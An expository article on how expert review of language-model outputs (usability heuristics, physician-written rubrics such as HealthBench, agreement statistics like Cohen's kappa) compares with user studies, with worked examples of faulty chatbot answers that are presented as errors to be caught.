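# Expert Review of Language Model Outputs, and How It Compares with User Studies

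## What expert review is and how it is checked against users

In expert review of a language model, people with relevant professional knowledge judge its responses without testing the model on its intended users. A physician might score a chatbot's answers to medical questions for accuracy and safety, or a usability specialist might work through a dialogue to find where users would get stuck. In a user study, the intended users or stand-ins for them use the system or read its responses. A stand-in plays the part of an intended user, as when an actor presents a patient's symptoms or a teacher writes to a chatbot as a pupil would. Researchers record the participants' ratings, their behaviour or the results they get. These measures can disagree, because someone can rate an answer highly and then act on it wrongly.

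People usually choose expert review over user studies because it is cheaper and faster. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) was an early test of the method on telephone and videotex services. It lists among the method's advantages that it is cheap, needs no advance planning and can begin early in development. A user study requires someone to recruit participants, prepare tasks and observe the sessions. *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment* (Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, 2004) describes user testing as labour-intensive and very expensive, and expert inspection as quicker but sometimes much less reliable.

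Language models add two more reasons for expert review. First, an unvetted model may give dangerous advice, so a team that wants to know how it answers someone in crisis has good reason to have a clinician read the answers before users do. Second, the person asking cannot see some errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a drug does not know the right dose, so a confident wrong number looks much like a correct one. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) point out in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* that laypeople, particularly those with limited health literacy, may struggle to judge conflicting or harmful health information. A high rating from such a user may reflect little more than how convincing the answer sounded. However, a physician who already understands an explanation is badly placed to tell whether a frightened patient would.

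### Four instruments

Heuristics are a short list of general design principles that reviewers use as a checklist when they inspect an interface or a dialogue. Nielsen and Molich's nine heuristics include "speak the user's language" and "provide clearly marked exits". Researchers have since written lists for chatbots. The reviewer produces a list of suspected problems, often with a severity rating for each.

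A rubric is a written set of criteria, often weighted with points, that a reviewer uses to score a response. For a question about chest pain, a response might gain points for telling the person to call an ambulance and lose points for advising them to wait until morning. Physicians have written many rubrics of this kind. Because the criteria are explicit, a team can give them to an automated grader, a language model that applies a rubric or compares responses in place of a human expert. Someone then also has to check how well the grader agrees with the experts.

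In a blind pairwise comparison, a reviewer chooses between two pieces of work without knowing who or what made each. Blinding keeps the reviewer's opinion of machines from affecting the verdict, as long as the style does not reveal which piece a machine made. The verdict is relative, so one piece wins even when both are poor.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or faulty output so that developers can find and measure the faults. It is the method best suited to rare and serious failures, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the testers are trying to cause them.

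### Usability inspection and the first figures

Checking experts against users began in research on software interfaces. When Nielsen and Molich wrote, the standard user test was the thinking-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking while they work through tasks. A survey they cite found that only 6% of Danish companies with software projects used this method. Developers mostly looked at a design and gave an opinion. Collections of written guidelines had about a thousand rules, which put developers off, and Nielsen and Molich cut these down to nine principles that could be taught in a single lecture. They called the resulting procedure heuristic evaluation.

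They then measured how well it worked in four experiments. In the first, 37 computer science students inspected printed screens from a Danish videotex service with 52 known problems. In the second, 77 readers of a Danish computer magazine, mostly computing professionals, sent in critiques of a one-page design with 30 known problems. In the last two, another 34 students dialled into telephone services, one for a savings bank and one for Copenhagen's buses. On average, a single evaluator found 51% of the known problems in the videotex service, 38% in the one-page design, 26% in the bank service and 20% in the bus service. Nielsen and Molich thought the telephone services had the lowest rates because speech disappears once spoken, leaving evaluators nothing to study.

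Evaluators' skill did not carry over well from one interface to another either. Among the students who inspected both telephone services, performance on one explained about a third of the variation in performance on the other. Pooling evaluators' reports works because weak evaluators sometimes caught problems that strong ones missed. When Nielsen and Molich combined the reports of randomly chosen evaluators, the share of problems found rose quickly up to about five evaluators and levelled off at around ten. They expected five evaluators to find about two thirds of the problems, and recommended using three to five who work independently before comparing findings.

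If each evaluator has probability *p* of finding any given problem, and they work independently, *n* evaluators together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of the problems. Five evaluators find 83% when *p* is 0.3 and 67% when *p* is 0.2. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling because it ignores that some problems are harder to spot than others. For example, only 12% of evaluators noticed that the bus service organized some of its information by the company's internal departments, although the public knew only bus numbers.

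These experiments have two limitations. The evaluators were students and computing professionals, and Nielsen and Molich believed that usability experts would do better. More seriously, the lists of "known" problems were not based on user tests. Nielsen and Molich drew up the lists and added any valid problems the evaluators found. They argued that most items were obvious faults by the standards of the field, and that with at least 34 people working through each system, someone would almost certainly have complained about any major problem. They also reported rather few false positives, but they judged this from the evaluators' reports without a formal count.

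Cockton and Woolrych (2001), in *Understanding inspection methods*, got a very different result by testing predictions against real users. They had 99 analysts, working in groups, apply heuristic evaluation to the drawing editor of an office application, then ran user tests with tasks designed to expose every predicted problem. They found that 65% of the predictions were false. The heuristics did little to help analysts reject improbable predictions, and mostly led them to confirm those predictions wrongly. Analysts' knowledge of the users, the tasks and the application was more useful. This is some support for having professionals from the relevant field review language model outputs, and a reason to be cautious about giving a checklist to whoever is available.

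### Measuring experts against users

A reviewer can fail by missing problems or by inventing them. Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, proposed measures that keep the two apart and then combine them:

- Thoroughness = real problems the experts reported ÷ all real problems
- Prediction precision = real problems the experts reported ÷ all problems the experts reported
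- Effectiveness = thoroughness × prediction precision

In practice, a "real" problem is usually one that users encountered in a test. The usability literature calls the second ratio "validity". This can be confusing because validity in the broad sense means whether a method measures what it is meant to measure, and a single ratio is not enough to establish that.

Suppose experts report 20 problems, users encounter 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The experts missed six of the problems users encountered, so thoroughness is 9/15, or 0.60. No user encountered 11 of the problems the experts reported, so prediction precision is 9/20, or 0.45. Effectiveness is the product of the two, 0.27. Multiplying them stops a reviewer from scoring well by reporting every conceivable problem, which would push thoroughness towards 1 but make precision very low.

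Pooling evaluators' lists can also lower precision, which the 1990 figures don't reflect. Adding evaluators never lowers thoroughness, but Nielsen and Molich observed that a given false positive usually comes from only one person, so a merged list collects everybody's. If five evaluators each report the same six real problems plus two false ones that nobody else reports, each has a precision of 0.75, but the pooled list has a precision of 0.38.

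*Heuristic evaluation* (Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir, 2007) reports a study of EducaNext, a web portal where teachers share course materials. Twenty evaluators, nearly all final-year computer science students, inspected the portal and made 85 distinct predictions, after duplicates were merged. Ten university staff then worked through eight tasks on the portal while thinking aloud, and met 58 distinct problems, 32 of which the evaluators had predicted. Thoroughness was therefore 0.55, prediction precision 0.38 and effectiveness 0.21. The precision is close to the 0.35 implied by Cockton and Woolrych's result, but evaluators in both studies inspected from a list of heuristics. Precision could be quite different for, say, a cardiologist looking for wrong statements about heart drugs.

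### When a false alarm may be real

All of this treats the user test's results as the truth. A test with a dozen people and a handful of tasks will miss some problems, so a problem that reviewers correctly predicted is counted as a false alarm if no participant runs into it.

*A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods* (Maguire and Isherwood, 2019) examined two commercial websites, one for shopping and one for flights. Sixteen reviewers with some usability background found 166 distinct problems, and 16 ordinary users found 36. Only 9% of the combined total, or roughly 17 problems, appeared on both lists, giving the reviewers a prediction precision of about 0.10. But the reviewers could explore the sites freely while the users followed set tasks, so many of the unconfirmed problems were probably on pages that no user opened, which would make the precision figure misleadingly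 low. The users' problems were slightly more severe on average (2.02 against 1.71 on a standard severity scale), which suggests that the reviewers also listed many trivial problems.

An incomplete user test can make the measures too high or too low. In *Applying User Testing Data to UEM Performance Metrics*, Chattratichart and Brodie derived the size of the error. If *H* problems appear on both lists and *F* of the supposed false alarms are real, the experts' true effectiveness equals the calculated figure multiplied by (1 + *F*/*H*)² and by the effectiveness of the user test. In the earlier example, suppose that the product has 20 problems, of which the test exposed 15. If three of the experts' 11 false alarms are among the five problems the test missed, the experts found 12 of the 20 real problems, and 12 of their 20 reports were right. Their true effectiveness is then 0.36, not the calculated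 0.27. If none of the 11 is real, they found only 9 of the 20 problems, and their true effectiveness is 0.20. The people running the test don't know which case applies, so Chattratichart and Brodie advise using these values to compare methods, not as absolute scores.

Woolrych and colleagues answer the objection with what they call falsification testing. They take each prediction, work out what difficulty it implies, and write a user task that should cause that difficulty. One prediction about the drawing editor was that users would find the toolbar buttons small and hard to tell apart, so the tasks made users change the colours of objects and the sizes of text. If users complete such tasks without the predicted difficulty, the researchers can call the prediction false with some confidence. Cockton and Woolrych built their user tests this way, and so did Hvannberg and colleagues for most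 of their predictions, so poor coverage alone is unlikely to explain the low precision in their studies. Because the tasks steer users towards suspected faults, this kind of test cannot give a fair figure for thoroughness.

Even with carefully designed tasks, a user study needs enough users. In the EducaNext study, 24 of the 58 problems affected only one of the ten participants, so an eleventh would very likely have run into a new problem. Rare faults are much harder to find. A test with 100 users has only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that affects one user in a thousand, and such a fault is serious in a product with millions of users. If an expert says that a chatbot will occasionally give lethal advice, a small user study that finds no instance is therefore very weak evidence against the claim.

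User test results, the standard for checking expert review, depend a fair amount on the judgement of the experts who analyze them. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators detected 93 problems, but only 20% were detected by all four, and 46% were each detected by only one evaluator. *Is the notion of validity valid in HCI practice?*, a paper on human-computer interaction, goes further and argues that practitioners evaluating a real product cannot calculate these measures at all, and should use inspection and user tests to supplement each other. That seems right for a team with one product and one small test. The ratios are still useful for judging whether experts can replace users, provided that the reader knows what tasks the users had and how many users took part.

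### Agreement among experts

The videotape finding is an example of the evaluator effect, in which evaluators who apply the same method to the same system report markedly different problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three common methods, including thinking-aloud tests, and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect held for novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

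These figures are the number of problems that both evaluators reported, divided by the number that either reported. Hvannberg and colleagues got an average of 0.046, which means that a typical pair of evaluators, with about eight reports each, had less than one problem in common. Their ten users also differed a good deal in the problems they had (0.101). MeasuringU, a usability research firm, later had two veterans and two beginners inspect two car-rental sites. Of the 22 problems they found, four were reported by all four people and eight by only one. The beginners found six that both veterans had missed.

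Reviews of language models more often give every expert the same set of responses and ask for a verdict on each. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of responses on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high, because two reviewers who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the chance agreement, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. To get *c*, imagine that each reviewer hands out verdicts at random but in the same proportions as before. Take two reviewers who each judge 100 responses and agree on 92 of them, in two different situations:

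| | Verdicts split evenly | Nearly all "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "safe" | 46 | 90 |
| Both choose "unsafe" | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first chooses "unsafe" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second chooses "unsafe" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the even case, each reviewer calls half the responses safe, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. In the lopsided case, each reviewer calls 94 of the 100 responses safe, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is then only about 0.29, even though the reviewers disagree just as often, because such high chance agreement leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

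In real data too, kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reworks a study in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no finding on 53 of 60 eyes. With 52 joint "yes" verdicts and one joint "no", kappa was 0.18. Changing that split to 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the distortion becomes evident once more than about 60% of cases have the condition being judged, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, is much more stable.

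Whether the low value is a fault in kappa depends on what one wants to know. In the right-hand column, ten responses were called unsafe by at least one reviewer, and only two of those by both. A safety review is mainly concerned with those ten responses, so 0.29 describes the situation better than 92% does. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains critics' fair objection that two experts may agree on the common verdict because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there, and kappa gives them no credit for it. The four counts are more informative than either summary, and readers cannot work them out from kappa alone.

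Even a kappa of 1 would mean only that the experts agree with one another, not that they are right about users. Physicians share training and vocabulary, and a panel of them can agree unanimously that a leaflet is clear when its readers cannot follow it. In the EducaNext study, among the 32 problems that appeared on both lists, the number of evaluators who reported a problem correlated only weakly with the number of users who met it (0.23, not statistically significant). With 32 problems the estimate is rough, but it does not support the common assumption that the problems most reviewers flag are the ones most users will encounter.

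### Usual practice in health care

Much of the expert review of language models has taken place in health care, where review practices are fairly uniform. Yang and colleagues collected 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged the reliability of model responses. All but one of the studies included ChatGPT. Forty-seven used five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two, fewer than the three to five that Nielsen and Molich recommended for inspecting a telephone menu.

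Researchers mostly improvised their scoring instruments. Twenty-four studies used five-point scales, and 23 used rubrics the researchers had made themselves. Two studies relied only on a validated instrument, a standard questionnaire whose properties earlier research had examined, and 14 combined several approaches. The same word often meant different things. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another. Five studies did not define what they scored. The limitation the studies reported most often was reviewer subjectivity, and some reported that reviewers interpreted the same criterion differently or could not distinguish neighbouring points on the scale.

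Yang and colleagues also noticed a mismatch in some studies, where clinicians rated qualities that depend on the person receiving the answer, such as comprehensibility and empathy. Understandability was a criterion in 27 of the 71 studies. Clinicians were the only judges in 56 studies, and in nine they shared a panel with patients, caregivers, students or other non-clinicians.

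## Usability checklists for chatbots

In 1994 Nielsen revised the 1990 heuristics into a list of ten that usability reviewers still use widely. He had mostly screens and menus in mind, but many problems with chatbots occur in the conversation. In *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2021), Langevin, Lordon and colleagues adapted the ten for chatbots and voice assistants. Their work predates ChatGPT, and the chatbot they tested asked prepared questions and offered set answers.

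### Drafting the list

Langevin and colleagues took 131 design suggestions from 56 papers and sorted them under Nielsen's heuristics. Suggestions that fitted none of these led to new heuristics about explaining what the system can do, keeping track of context and protecting privacy. They also compared their draft list with the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, roughly to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Truthfulness had no proper counterpart in the draft, so they added a "Veracity" heuristic, which required accurate information.

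Nine experts then rated the relevance of the 13 draft heuristics from 1 to 5. All nine had designed or built conversational agents, although three had never carried out a heuristic evaluation. Langevin and colleagues dropped "Help and documentation", which scored only 2.7. Veracity scored 3.8, as high as some heuristics that were kept, but respondents commented that truthfulness might not be a necessary usability requirement, so they merged it into a broader heuristic, "Trustworthiness". That was defensible for a scripted chatbot, whose developers can check every line before release, but a language model composes each answer afresh, so nobody can check its answers in advance.

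After a further revision the list had 11 heuristics:

| Heuristic | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | Users can tell what the system is doing, without a flood of updates |
| Match between system and the real world | The wording and voice suit the users, and the conversation opens, proceeds and ends smoothly |
| User control and freedom | Users can easily back out of a mistake, undo and redo |
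| Consistency and standards | Users get consistent responses however they phrase a request, in a steady style |
| Error prevention | The system copes with pauses, interruptions and dead ends, and confirms before acting |
| Help and guidance | Users learn during the dialogue what the system can do, and can find help easily |
| Flexibility and efficiency of use | Users can choose a suitable way to give and receive information, and experts have shortcuts |
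| Aesthetic, minimalist and engaging design | Exchanges are short and relevant, and users can extend them if they wish |
| Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors | Error messages explain the problem in plain language and suggest a solution |
| Context preservation | The system keeps track of earlier messages, if possible across sessions |
| Trustworthiness | The system protects private data, is truthful and does not claim to be human |

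### Two rounds of evaluation

The first round used two systems. One was an add-on for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that reads and sends messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Langevin and colleagues chose it partly for its low customer ratings, so that evaluators would have problems to find. The other was an unfinished text chatbot that asks people in hospital emergency departments about their health, housing and employment. Sixteen evaluators, mostly graduate students, inspected each system using either the new list or Nielsen's. To compare the lists, Langevin and colleagues left out the most experienced evaluators and counted the issues found by the six most productive people in each group.

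The new list did better than Nielsen's on the voice assistant and worse on the chatbot. Langevin and colleagues then reworded the new list to cover the issues it had missed. For example, someone using Nielsen's list had noticed text overflowing from the answer options, so the revised list explicitly mentions visual design. Eight freelancers then inspected the same chatbot, four using the revised list and four using Nielsen's.

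| Round and system | Evaluators counted per list | Known issues | Found with the new list | Found with Nielsen's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, voice assistant | 6 | 42 | 30 (71%) | 23 (55%) |
| First, chatbot | 6 | 53 | 23 (43%) | 29 (55%) |
| Second, chatbot, revised list | 4 | 63 | 35 (56%) | 28 (44%) |

The second-round result is weaker than it looks. Langevin and colleagues had revised the list to catch known issues in this chatbot, and they did not test the final version on a system that had not been used to develop it. The freelancers with the new list also rated themselves as more experienced in heuristic evaluation (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5). With only four people per list, one strong evaluator could account for the difference of seven issues.

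More importantly, neither round included a user test. The "known issues" were those that Langevin and colleagues found in their own inspection plus those the evaluators reported, minus any that rested on a misunderstanding. The percentages are therefore shares of the issues reviewers noticed, and they don't measure thoroughness, the share of users' problems that a review finds. The precision of the reviewers' predictions is also unknown. Langevin and colleagues' inspection flagged dialogue written at an advanced reading level, which could well matter in an emergency department, but no patient confirmed that or any other issue.

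### Severity ratings

Counting problems gives a misaligned button the same weight as a dangerous instruction, so reviewers usually add a severity rating. On the common scale, 0 means no usability problem, 1 a cosmetic one, 2 a minor one, 3 a major one and 4 a catastrophe. Raters are supposed to consider how often the problem occurs, how badly it affects people and whether it persists.

Four members of Langevin's team rated the severity of the chatbot's issues. In the second round, issues found only with the new list averaged 1.8, those found only with Nielsen's averaged 2.1, and those found with both averaged 2.4. Counting only issues rated above 2, evaluators found 24 with the new list and 21 with Nielsen's, so the net gain of seven issues included three severe ones. This is some evidence that the new list helps evaluators find more than trivial issues. But the raters had written the list,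 and a reviewer's severity rating is still a prediction about users.

### Twenty-four COVID-19 chatbots

A checklist can also produce scores for comparing products. Höhn and Bongard-Blanchy, in *Heuristic Evaluation of COVID-19 Chatbots*, reviewed 24 chatbots that health authorities, companies and others offered early in the pandemic. Most checked symptoms or answered common questions. Höhn and Bongard-Blanchy kept Nielsen's ten headings and added two, "Context understanding" and "Interaction management capabilities". The second includes recognising a greeting or a request for clarification. They divided the 12 heuristics into 39 checks, such as whether the chatbot offers a permanent menu.

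Two experts, one with a doctorate in user experience and one with a doctorate in chatbots, scored every applicable check as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their agreement was good for this kind of work (Cohen's kappa was 0.72), and the narrow checks probably helped. When their scores differed, they kept the higher one, so the results are slightly inflated.

The chatbots scored 83% for matching the real world, mainly because they used familiar language, but only 17% for user control and 21% for context understanding. None understood a user's attempt to clear up a misunderstanding. Thirteen of the 24 had no conversational functions and were in effect forms inside a chat window. Höhn and Bongard-Blanchy thought an ordinary website could often have done the job better.

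The overall ranking favors chatbots to which more heuristics applied, because a heuristic that did not apply added nothing to the total. A symptom checker that worked only through buttons, for example, could not reach the maximum of 12 points. Suve, a chatbot available in English and Estonian, came first with 7.8. Dividing each total by the number of applicable heuristics puts the symptom checker Infermedica first at 0.78, with Apple's symptom checker at 0.71 and Suve at 0.65.

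None of the 39 checks assessed whether the medical information was correct. The review also did not include users, and Höhn and Bongard-Blanchy wrote that observing users would reveal the most critical shortcomings.

### A worked example

Both checklists predate today's language models, but a reviewer can still apply them to one. Suppose a father tells a pharmacy's chatbot that his six-year-old has a fever. A few messages later he asks how much ibuprofen to give, and gets this invented answer:

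> Great question! Ibuprofen is an NSAID with antipyretic properties. Take 400 mg every six hours. I have checked your medical records and this is safe for you. Would you like to see our offers on vitamins?

A reviewer using five of Langevin's heuristics might record the following:

| Heuristic | Problem | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Context preservation | The answer gives an adult dose, although the patient is six | 4 |
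| Trustworthiness | The chatbot has no access to medical records, so the reassurance is false | 4 |
| Help and guidance | The father does not learn what the chatbot can't do, or how to reach a pharmacist | 3 |
| Match between system and the real world | Many parents will not know "NSAID" or "antipyretic" | 2 |
| Aesthetic, minimalist and engaging design | The offer of vitamins is irrelevant | 1 |

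Suppose the chatbot had instead answered, "Give your son 400 mg every six hours." That answer is short, plain and takes account of the child, but the dose is still an adult's. A usability specialist who doesn't know children's doses could easily pass it. It is arguably the more dangerous of the two answers, because the father has less reason to doubt it. "Trustworthiness" covers truthfulness, but the specialist has no way to check the figure. The severity rating doesn't help either if reviewers apply it literally, because Langevin and colleagues told evaluators to rate how much an issue limits people's ability to use the system, and a wrong dose doesn't limit that.

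### Lists for language models

Some newer lists include a separate item for accuracy. *HEUXIVA* (2025) presents 13 heuristics for voice assistants, one of which, "Information accuracy", requires answers to be truthful, brief and relevant. Eight experts gave this heuristic one of the two lowest scores for ease of use, though it was still a reasonable 3.9 out of 5.

*Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* shows why a separate accuracy score matters. The chatbot used a language model to explain results to people whose screening had found a hereditary cancer syndrome. Experts rated its answers on qualities that included tone, clarity, robustness and two kinds of accuracy, one about the test results and one about the screening programme. Tone and ease of use scored highest, at 4.25, while accuracy about the programme scored lowest, at 3.25, with individual ratings from 1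 to 5. A review of usability alone would have missed the low accuracy score.

Another list covers the whole product, including menus and settings. In *Evaluating the Usability and Ethical Implications of Graphical User Interfaces* (2025), 12 staff of an Australian research organisation tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with four people testing each. They used Nielsen's ten heuristics plus guidance, trustworthiness, adaptation to the user's growing experience, and relevance to context. All four ChatGPT testers found its answers generic, and three criticised the lack of references. Two of the four Gemini testers complained of long answers.

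I would not lean heavily on these counts.

The form gave testers a list of issues to choose from, which makes complaints more likely. One task was to request a 1,000-word blog post, so some answers were naturally long. The models tested dated from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

Language models add a further difficulty because the same question can produce a different answer each time. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) had GPT-4o inspect 30 websites against Nielsen's heuristics, three times each. The runs agreed on 84% of verdicts about whether an issue was present, but the average kappa was 0.50. The model was the reviewer in that study, but a chatbot under review can vary in the same way. Langevin's consistency heuristic covers users who phrase a request differently, and a reviewer could extend it by repeating the same question. If a fault appears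 in one answer out of five, a reviewer who reads one answer has an 80% chance of missing it. Reading ten independent answers cuts that to about 11%.

### Checklist reviews and user tests of the same system

*HEUXIVA* went further than Langevin's study by including users. Three evaluators inspected a Google Nest Mini speaker with an early version of the new list, and three others used Langevin's. Evaluators found more problems with the new list, but did better on severe ones with Langevin's. Twelve people aged 22 to 28 then carried out eight tasks on the same device and met 20 problems. All 20 fitted one of the new list's heuristics, which *HEUXIVA* treats as evidence that the list is effective. This evidence is weak because almost any problem can be matched to one of 13 broad principles after the fact. A stronger test would count how many of the 20 the evaluators had reported beforehand.

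Alduhailan, Alshamari and Wahsheh (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison and Evaluation of AI-Powered Healthcare Mobile Applications’ Usability*, combined an expert review with a larger user test. Usability experts applied a 13-item checklist to three symptom-checking apps, Ada, Mediktor and WebMD, and 30 lay users completed five tasks on each. Users rated Ada the most usable, yet the experts listed 32 problems in it. All three apps failed the checks on explanation because none showed a confidence level or gave an interpretable reason for its advice. User satisfaction scores can't confirm or refute a finding like this, because users may be content with an app that doesn't explain its advice.

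Users can also be satisfied with a system whose answers experts sometimes find inaccurate. *Development and Usability Assessment of a Health Education Conversational Agent* describes a chatbot for patients with gastric cancer. In the last round of testing before patients used it, raters judged 31 of 38 answers (82%) accurate. Twenty-eight participants then gave it an average score of 91.9 on a chatbot usability questionnaire. The questionnaire measured things like ease of navigation, so the high score does not contradict the raters' judgments, but a reader could not tell from it that about one in five test answers had been wrong.

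The gap looks even wider in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients. Users reported comprehensibility of 84.1%, while an automated grader using a rheumatologist-guided scheme rated only 21.9% of answers ready for patients. But two rheumatologists who rated a sample of the answers agreed closely with each other and gave the top rating far more often than the grader did. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts and users may therefore have come from the grader.

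## HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians

A usability specialist with a checklist can approve an answer that gives the wrong dose without noticing the error. Someone who knows the right dose can prevent this by writing it into a rubric beforehand. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Other researchers have since used the rubrics to grade Google's search summaries, adapted some of them for Japan, and analysed how often the physicians disagreed with one another.

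### How a rubric produces a score

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Each criterion describes one thing the reply might contain and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the rubrics in *Does the Citation Matter?* to grade AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. One criterion they quote gives 7 points to a reply that "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another subtracts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The median rubric in their study had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria had negative points.

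A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, with no partial credit. The score is the total for all the criteria the reply meets, divided by the maximum, which is the sum of the positive points. Suppose someone has burnt their hand on a pan, and a chatbot gives this invented reply:

> Hold your hand under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover the burn loosely with cling film. Ice will help with the pain.

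With four invented criteria, the grading might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | +8 | Met | 8 |
| Explains which burns need medical attention | +6 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests covering the burn with cling film or a clean dressing | +4 | Met | 4 |
| Recommends putting ice or butter on the burn | −7 | Met | −7 |

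A negative criterion is "met" when the reply makes the mistake it describes. The maximum is 8 + 6 + 4, or 18, and the reply gets 5, so it scores 5/18, or 0.28. Without the sentence about ice, it would have scored 12/18, or 0.67. A reply that only recommended ice would score −7/18, or −0.39. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations, but if a model's average is negative, HealthBench sets its overall score to zero.

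The criteria cover only what the physician thought of in advance. If the chatbot had also told the user to burst any blisters, none of the four criteria would apply and the score would stay the same. HealthBench partly deals with this by reusing general criteria, called consensus criteria, across many conversations. One of them is that the reply contains no factual errors.

General criteria are a weak safeguard, though. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria they examined but only 43% of the question-specific ones. Of the summaries, 93% passed the general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the summaries made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check.

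The AI Overviews earned 38% of the available points overall. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, so the score does not mean that most of what they told users was wrong. The summaries averaged 283 words, and HealthBench's physicians wrote the rubrics for slightly longer replies.

Physicians don't score highly on such rubrics either. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases. A separate group of physicians judged that these answers met 34% of the criteria on average. A rubric score therefore mostly measures how much of a long list of desirable content a reply covers, and a safe, sensible reply can score low.

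### Where physicians disagreed

OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of replies and published their judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Of these cases, 94% had two physician judges and the rest had up to five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

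Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because 77% of their verdicts were "met". Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.36. The cases also cover only 34 criteria, all of them consensus criteria, so they don't show how far physicians agree on the thousands of criteria that each apply to a single conversation.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a variance decomposition to find out where the variation in verdicts came from. With each "met" counted as 1 and each "not met" as 0, the variance measures how widely the verdicts spread around their average, and the decomposition divides that variance among possible sources. If some physicians are stricter than others, their average verdicts will differ, and the size of those differences determines the physicians' share. If some criteria are harder to meet than others, the averages for the criteria will differ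 too. The residual is the variance that neither source explains.

Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and criteria for 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%. A typical physician's pass rate was about 7 percentage points from the average, and a typical criterion's was about 17 points from it. So a few harsh graders were not the main cause of the disagreement. Seven physicians stood out, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

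The 81.8% is a share of the variation in verdicts, not of the disagreement between physicians. Some of that variation comes from differences between good and bad replies, which both physicians may recognise. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of how much. The variance within a pair of physicians is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, and the residual variance is 0.148. After allowing for differences in strictness, a bit over a quarter of the residual comes from differences between replies that both physicians noticed. The rest comes from physicians judging the same reply differently.

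Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement between physicians, depending on the method. They found no clear difference in disagreement rates between any two medical specialties. A model given the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on. A team therefore could not use these methods to send only the contentious cases to extra reviewers.

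A physician may also judge the same case differently a second time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be large, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Borderline replies and missing context

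Physicians disagreed most often on borderline replies. If a reply to the person with the burnt hand recommends cooling it "for several minutes", one physician might decide this is close enough to the criterion's 20 minutes, and another might not. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where the pass rate was below one half, and on 1.9% of cases where nearly every verdict was "met".

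Part of this pattern is automatic, because the pass rate and the disagreement are calculated from the same verdicts. When two physicians split, the pass rate for that case is 50% by definition. Borgohain and Mariathas reduced this problem by leaving each case out when they estimated the quality of its reply. The pattern remained, but it then explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the conversation involved no uncertainty, and on 28.0% where it lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing. The odds of disagreement (split cases per unanimous case) were 2.55 times as high in the second group. A second set of labels covered only missing context, which raised the odds 1.56 times.

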